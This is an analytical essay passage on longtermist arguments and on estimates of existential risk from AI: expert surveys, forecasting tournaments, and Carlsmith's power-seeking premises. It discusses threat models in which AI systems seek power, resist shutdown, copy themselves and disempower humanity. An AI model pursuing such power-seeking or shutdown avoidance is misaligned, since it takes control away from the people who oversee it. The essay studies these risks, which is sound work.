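In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity has reached a period in which technology has given people the power to destroy themselves, but their wisdom has not kept up. He put the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI, the largest part, at one in ten. He called this situation unsustainable and expected humanity either to bring the risk under control within a few centuries or to lose its future.

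The arithmetic partly supports him. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 0.4% chance of lasting thirty. If humanity survives into the distant future, the risk will almost certainly have fallen. But this doesn't make a fall likely, because humanity could go extinct while the risk is still high.

Ord is hopeful because he thinks humanity may mature. He compares it to a young person who could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, and would then act to reduce the risk. In a passage that *What is existential security* reprints, he adds that people would have to make the risk very low this century and then keep lowering it, though it need not fall to zero. A constant risk of 0.1% a century eventually brings extinction, but if the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth each century, the total over all time is about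 1%.

Thorstad thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail, and he doubts that the particular virtues could do enough. Unity, for example, would give a world government at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's people, which already bears 5% of the loss. He thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change. This argument seems incomplete, because a world government could also enforce a ban that no country could enforce alone. His argument about patience is stronger. Voters would have to accept large sacrifices for people in the far future, and they might well remove a government that was much more patient than they were.

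He has a higher opinion of an economic argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2020. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises and then falls towards zero. But consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can be used to send one towards it. And the model assumes that society spends its resources optimally, which pessimists say society is failing to do.

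Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars. Colonies many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat from another colony, but people won't build them for many millennia, and by then the perils would have lasted too long.

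### Superintelligence as the end of the danger

AI itself might also end the time of perils. A superintelligence with good goals might detect engineered diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The perils would then last only until someone built one, perhaps within this century. Bostrom raised a version of this idea in *Superintelligence*, where a single agent gains enough control over civilisation to manage its risks. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote but does not try to answer it, because it depends on questions about AI that he could not settle in one paper.

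This gap is important because the people most worried about AI also have the most reason to accept the idea. If they think a superintelligence could kill everyone despite all resistance, they must think it enormously powerful, and a safe one might use the same power to protect people. Still, protection may be much harder than destruction, because a protector has to stop every attack for millions of years. If several superintelligences compete, none may be able to keep the peace. And if one controls everything, a mistake in its goals could last forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

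Anyone who doubts that machines will become so powerful should doubt both that AI will threaten humanity and that it will protect humanity. They might still worry that AI will help terrorists, for example, but they would need another reason to expect the danger to pass.

### How probable the safe future has to be

Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has replied that they don't have to be conclusive, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

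A worked case bears him out. Suppose that this century's risk is 20%. There is a 99% chance that it will stay there for good, and a 1% chance that it will fall next century to one in a million. Surviving this century is then worth

1 + (0.99 × 4) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 10,005 centuries

Halving the risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so it is worth about 1,000 centuries. If the risk were certain to stay at 20%, the same reduction would be worth half a century. A critic who wants the possibility of safety to add no more than another half-century must put its probability below one in 200,000. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom and space colonies don't seem strong enough to support a figure that low.

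But this reply works only if the risk falls in later centuries. Suppose someone is unsure whether the risk is 20% in every century or one in a million in every century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in either case, so her uncertainty adds nothing. The later risk must also be extremely small. If it fell only to 1%, a 1% chance of that fall would add just a tenth of a century.

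Matthew Rendall makes a similar reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quoting Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If that is right, longtermists can defend their case without relying on tiny probabilities. But Beckstead's view is not obviously right. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of about one in 14 million per century, and ignorance about the distant future gives little reason to expect a risk that low.

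### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad turned from simple models to published estimates. He published the final version in *Ethics* in 2024, without "Three" in the title.

The first alleged mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over all of them. His example is Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives. Bostrom's future lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need a risk per century, *r*, such that

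(1 − *r*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁸

which makes *r* about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. A reduction that sounds minute turns out to require every later generation to be extraordinarily safe, and no generation can control what its successors do.

Bostrom could reply that he meant a one in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, followed by a future in which the danger has passed. His arithmetic is correct on that reading, and his mistake was to leave this assumption about the future out of the calculation, although he argued for it elsewhere in his paper.

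The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything that an action leaves unchanged. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would lower the risk in every century by 1% of its level, and that a population of 10 billion would otherwise last for a million years. They used three estimates of how often such catastrophes happen. The table shows how Thorstad's corrections change the cost calculated from the middle estimate.

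| Assumptions | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century | $7,100–20,000 |
| The same, but the spending lowers the risk only this century | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, and a lower risk only this century | $1,800–5,000 |

Preventing a plague adds fewer years to human history if something else is likely to wipe out humanity soon. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so they look much better than plague prevention after the corrections. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, and by that standard plague prevention is still good value under some of the corrected estimates.

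The third alleged mistake is to assume that the population will be as large as the available space and resources allow. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people living on the Earth for another 500 million years, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Demographers expect the population to stop growing by 2100 and then to shrink. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and about 2.3 by 2022. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, there will be at most 20 to 30 billion more births, about 2 million times fewer than in MacAskill's example.

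A forecast of births over many centuries is fragile, however, and the total depends mostly on whether the decline ever stops. Groups that have large families might grow as a share of the population, or technology might make it easier to raise children. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the largest families, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to think a recovery is unlikely, but even a 1% chance of one that leads to MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected 5 × 10¹⁴ lives.

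The argument about population also has an implication that few longtermists would welcome. People might never choose to fill the space available, but someone could program conscious machines to do so. A person who wants as many happy lives as possible might then care more about the safety of those machines than about human safety. Thorstad leaves readers to judge this implication for themselves.

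Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked longtermists on the Effective Altruism Forum for an answer. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in reply to Thorstad, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, that his corrections remove only a few factors of ten from an enormous number. If Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. The blogger also gives humanity a non-trivial chance of reaching a state in which the risk is close to zero. The reply depends on this second claim, because otherwise the 10⁵² people will almost certainly never live. If the claim is granted, the reply succeeds for anyone who maximises expected value without limit. Someone who doesn't will want to know how much of the total comes from futures she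 considers nearly impossible.

### How effects fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney examined how far the case depends on such futures. An action matters to the far future only if the difference it makes lasts that long. Preventing extinction today would stop making a difference if a later catastrophe killed everyone anyway, or if another intelligent species would by then have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take humanity's place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that the difference still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

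Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. The money could fund public health programmes, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life, or work to lower the chance that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. To estimate the effect of that work, he made the very cautious assumption that if everyone on Earth did nothing else for a thousand years, they would lower the risk by one percentage point. The $1 million buys 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of that total, so it lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

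If people stay on the Earth, where they now live about 6 billion healthy years each year, the expected benefit after the first thousand years is roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ *r* = 0.00012 ÷ *r* years of healthy life

This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million. Tarsney considers that threshold extremely demanding, but it also reflects his cautious assumptions. If the money lowered the risk by one in 10 billion, and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value, an *r* of 0.6% a year would be low enough.

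In his other model, people begin settling the stars in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The table gives the benefit of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the benefit from public health.

| Yearly rate *r* | Benefit relative to public health |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 |
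| 1 in a million | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The two are equal at about 1 in 7,400. Thorstad replied that settlers would spend perhaps a thousand years filling each new planet before moving to another. With that change, the rate has to be nearly ten times lower.

Nobody knows the true rate, and the low rates dominate any average. If someone is almost sure the rate is 1 in 1,000 but gives a 0.1% chance to 1 in a million, preventing extinction is 47,000 times better than public health. Even a one in a billion chance that the rate is 1 in 10 billion would make preventing extinction about 44 billion times better. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if people are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. If they aren't, the case depends on how likely they think it is that a civilisation will spread among the stars and last.

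### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that the money lowers the risk. According to the cluelessness objection, people often cannot know even that. Nobody can say, for example, whether the drive to the shops in Balfour's dialogue will make the next thousand years better or worse.

Hiller and Hasan would say that the good and bad possibilities cancel in such a case. Cases are harder when there are real reasons on both sides. AI safety research might make a catastrophe less likely, but it might also make AI systems more useful and so bring dangerous ones sooner. Suppose that a project will either lower the risk by one in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount, and that the evidence shows only that the chance of the good result is between 40% and 60%. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the expected effect is between losing 200 million lives and saving 200 million. Some philosophers hold that in such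 a case neither funding the project nor refusing to fund it is better than the other.

Critics can't easily use this to defend bed nets, because saving a child's life also has unpredictable long-term effects. Critics who ignore those effects because they are unknown need to explain why the unknown side effects of safety research should count.

Many longtermists have hoped that preventing extinction would avoid the problem of long-range forecasting. Forecasts of politics and economics become much less accurate within a few years, but extinction is permanent, so it is enough to know which actions make it less likely and that the future is worth having. Thorstad replies that writers on existential risk overlooked at least three factors that change their estimates enormously, so they have probably overlooked others. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but a weaker reason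 to doubt that preventing a catastrophe would be good at all, since the factors he found make the benefit smaller rather than negative.

### Possible people and bad futures

All of these calculations count a happy life that never begins as a loss. Some philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, have defended versions of neutrality, the view that it is good to make people happy but not, in itself, good to create happy people. On a strict version, the number of people who could have lived later is irrelevant. Thorstad concedes that neutrality might succeed as an objection even against astronomical numbers, but he thinks many other objections cannot do so on their own.

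Neutrality is difficult to state consistently. A certain child might never exist, might have a fairly good life, or might have an excellent one. If adding her leaves the world exactly as good as before, both worlds with her are as good as the world without her, and therefore as good as each other. But the world in which her life is excellent is plainly better than the one in which it is fairly good. A defender of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without her are not precisely comparable, but then has to explain how to choose between them. Most people also think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. If miserable lives count against the future and happy lives never count in its favour, nearly any long future looks worse than extinction.

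A compromise is to give possible people some weight, but less than people now alive. If they count for a thousandth as much, 10¹⁴ future lives are equivalent to 100 billion present ones, still more than ten times the current population. At a constant risk of 20% a century, though, humanity can expect only about 40 billion future lives, equivalent to 40 million present ones. The discount and Thorstad's objection together therefore reduce the stakes far more than either does alone.

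Doubts about whether the future will be good can do something that these corrections can't, which is to make survival count as a loss. Tarsney notes that the far future could contain vast amounts of suffering as well as happiness, and he leaves out the welfare of animals, which someone might argue would change his figures in either direction. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a good future worth +100 and a 40% chance of an equally bad one worth −100. The expected value is +20. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, it becomes

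(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 200) = −20

and a larger future only makes the result worse. On those figures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point loses 0.2 units. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 3.

Someone who accepts these numbers would put more effort into improving the future than into preventing human extinction. She could still want to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it would kill 8 billion people and because machines that replaced humanity might themselves create a great deal of suffering.

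## Expert estimates of the risk and their reliability, 2012 to 2026

Even someone who ignores the far future has to ask how likely AI is to kill 8 billion people. No such event has happened, so the estimates come from asking people for their opinions, or from splitting the event into steps and multiplying guesses at the probability of each. The estimates range from zero to more than 99%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

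For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Bostrom and Müller sent a survey in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people, including participants in specialist conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The 170 people who replied gave an average of 18% to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among the most cited authors. Only 29 of those 100 authors replied, although Bostrom and Müller had told them that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered.

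AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
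| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

In 2016 the question was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of that question.

| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Median | Mean |
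|---|---|---|
| AI causes such an outcome at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI causes it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 15.6%, and most of that comes from one person. An answer can be at most five points below a 5% median but up to 95 points above it, so a very high answer can move the mean much more than a very low one. The mean is the better summary if each respondent seems equally likely to be right, but the median is better if the highest answers seem careless.

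The third row of the table is also inconsistent with the first. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual made this mistake, but random groups of several hundred researchers should not differ in that direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods (2026), lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest edition, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but their even-chance date for the automation of every occupation was 56 years later.

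Most of the people AI Impacts invited never answered, and those who did might be unusually worried. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of very intelligent machines. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median estimate was still 5%. This last result is good evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had given the question little thought.

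Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before any mention of extinction. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she suspects that extinction accounts for a small share.

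Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers that were 21 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. On the general question the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that level. In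 2023, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues report, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

Of the same researchers, 34% said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic and 34% said a slower one would, though 72% wanted more safety research. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes.

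*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the survey's general question. Their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes polls of experts, so they are not an independent estimate of the risk.

### When 5% might mean one in 20 million

People who rarely think in probabilities may write "5%" to mean "unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by asking two groups of people about the chance of extinction. One group answered in percentages. The other first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were nearly a million times lower. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million, which is below the range that safety engineers usually work with.

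AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its surveys. It argues that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that it is hard to believe the many who wrote 20% or 50% meant something minuscule. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chances to notice such an error, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good replies, but they do not show which way of asking produces more accurate estimates. The examples of rare events may have corrected a tendency to overstate the risk, or they may have led people to give tiny numbers that were just as arbitrary.

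### Forecasting tournaments

The institute tried to get more careful answers through debate in a tournament on the risks to humanity, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments. The institute offered prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations. The table gives the median answers about AI.

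| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

Reports of the tournament often give only one of these figures. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI as near 3%. That was the specialists' estimate, and it was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

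Some of the short-term questions have since been settled. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to be less confident in the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, but a limited one, because the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

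In 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It had 11 people who were concerned about AI discuss the subject for eight weeks with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of catastrophe included a collapse that kept the population below a million for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

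The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. They disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome for humanity within a thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, with the sceptics thinking the world changes slowly and people would have time to respond.

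### Why experts disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing people together. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments they compared, each pair drawn from different speakers, the conclusions could not both be true. The share was 37% for arguments about jobs.

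The speakers disagreed about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people can recover from mistakes, but rarely about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He thinks countermeasures will keep up with each new danger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence would require software that stayed free of bugs for a century or more, because a single failure could be final.

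The study is limited because language models supplied unstated premises in 76% of the arguments, and because the guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts. But Koçak and colleagues and the institute's project used such different methods that their agreement deserves some weight. Their shared finding also explains why discussion achieves so little, since two people can share all the available facts and still expect different things from machines that don't exist.

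Some experts may also not know each other's arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanation would help, but people who find a subject implausible also have less reason to read about it. The sceptics in the institute's project barely changed their minds after hearing the arguments for eight weeks.

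One disagreement about causes is whether AI that improves AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that it would, because research gets harder as a field advances. For example, chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of their chips as they had in the early 1970s. This is a good objection to simply assuming an explosion, but it is less decisive if machines can supply the extra researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records that 25 leading researchers were still divided, with those at the frontier companies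 more inclined than academics to expect an explosion.

### Multiplying out the steps

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. He gave an even chance that AI would surpass people at almost everything in that time, and a one in five chance that this would then end in catastrophe. Stating the two parts separately may help where people disagree about causes and forecasts. Ord warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI.

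The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand their situation well enough to predict what power would let them do. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

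| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
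| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability of all six is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The result is sensitive to small changes. If each of the first five figures were a tenth higher (71.5% instead of 65%, and so on), it would be about 8%. By May 2022, Carlsmith himself had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and estimate the probabilities themselves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute arrived at more than 77%, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%, Tarsney at 3.5%, and Thorstad at 0.00002%, or one in 5 million. The reviewers disagreed even though they worked from the same list of premises, but the list lets a reader see which premise each of them rejects.

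Yudkowsky and Soares object that long lists of steps make almost anything look improbable. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, and people are reluctant to put any one step above 90%. The same method can give a high estimate of the risk if a writer divides survival into steps instead of disaster. Suppose humanity will survive only if five things all go right, each with a probability of 80%. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance of disaster is 67%.

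Steps that share a cause create another trap. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and a 70% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has a 20% chance. Considered alone, each step has a probability of

(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 41%

and someone who multiplies five such figures gets 1.2%. But if the first steps happen, AI is probably hard to control, so the later ones become much more likely. The correct answer is

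(0.3 × 0.9⁵) + (0.7 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 17.7%

Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. Estimating such probabilities is hard in practice. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then revise her other beliefs about AI and how well people handle it.

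None of this makes a single overall guess more trustworthy. Tversky and Kahneman found, when they asked forecasters about Poland, that a vivid story can make people overestimate how likely a sequence of events is. It seems sensible to divide the question in more than one way and compare the answers. If they differ by a factor of ten, the method probably can't settle much.

### Personal figures in 2026

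By 2026, people in the industry were stating their p(doom) in public. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), agreed that the danger was real and put the probability above 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which would leave about four years. Financial Express adds that Hubinger was giving a personal view and considered the risk from current models low.

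Other estimates were further apart. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance at 0%. Neither Huang nor Hubinger is disinterested, since Huang's company sells the hardware that AI runs on and Hubinger's job is to prevent the catastrophe he describes.

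Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | Death of all humans | 10 years | None |
| Median AI researcher, 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None |
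| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | None |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | None |

Hubinger and Ord both put the risk at about 10%, but Hubinger's estimate covers a period a tenth as long and a narrower outcome. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%. Hubinger's estimate doesn't commit him to that figure, because he may expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when people first build superintelligence.

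The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Suppose someone accepts Williams's estimate of a 70% risk if nobody slows down, thinks the risk would be 10% with a coordinated slowdown, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. Her overall estimate is 40%. A government deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the difference between 70% and 10%, which is an estimate of what its own action would achieve. The overall estimate is of little use for that decision.

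"Catastrophe" can also mean something far less severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM explains that the threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. Hubinger's outcome would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the million-death threshold.

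These figures are not independent either. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10% to 20% to account for the views of others. In September 2026 he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If experts adjust their figures towards one another, ten people who say 10% provide much less evidence than ten independent estimates would.

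### Whether policy can rest on the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI can't reliably guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often drivers of the same age have had them. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI catastrophe has none. People have suggested the species that humans drove extinct, or earlier technologies that transformed society, but those cases differ from AI in so many ways that the choice between them determines the estimate.

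Astronomers can make a fair estimate of the risk from asteroids large enough to kill everyone, even though such asteroids almost never strike, because they can use physics and the record of smaller impacts. There is no accepted theory of what advanced AI would do that could support a similar estimate. Carlsmith's premises can't replace such a theory, because each probability he multiplies is itself a judgement.

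That leaves subjective forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses in numerical form. Superforecasters have good records on elections and wars, but those records do not show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a danger has a true probability of one in 1,000, and it does not happen. A forecaster who said 5%, fifty times too high, scores

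(0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

while one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. The exaggeration costs almost nothing, given that a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. To show that her 5% was probably too high, about 59 similar dangers would have to pass without a disaster, and humanity does not face 59 independent threats of extinction from AI.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not test these estimates any better. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, Hubinger can say that he gave that outcome a 90% chance. Someone who now finds his 10% estimate and a sceptic's 0.1% equally credible should then lower her confidence in Hubinger's only from 50% to about 47%. Events leading up to a catastrophe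 could provide better evidence, but the participants in the institute's project could find few that would change their estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may build or publish owes them a justification they could accept, and that an estimate based on somebody's intuition does not provide one. They want governments to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

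Defenders of the estimates answer that declining to give a number doesn't avoid a judgement. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a system that would save 100,000 lives but might kill all 8 billion people. If it wants to save as many lives as it can in expectation, releasing the system makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

A company that releases it without mentioning probability has acted as if the chance were lower than that. Grace writes more generally that policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future", and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

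This reply shows that somebody has to make a judgement, but not that the median of a survey is the right one. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that a government can weigh risks without maximising expected lives. But their preferred policies also depend on a judgement. A government that chooses only measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible rejects every measure that would be worthwhile only if the risk were 5%. That is reasonable if the risk is tiny, but harmful otherwise.

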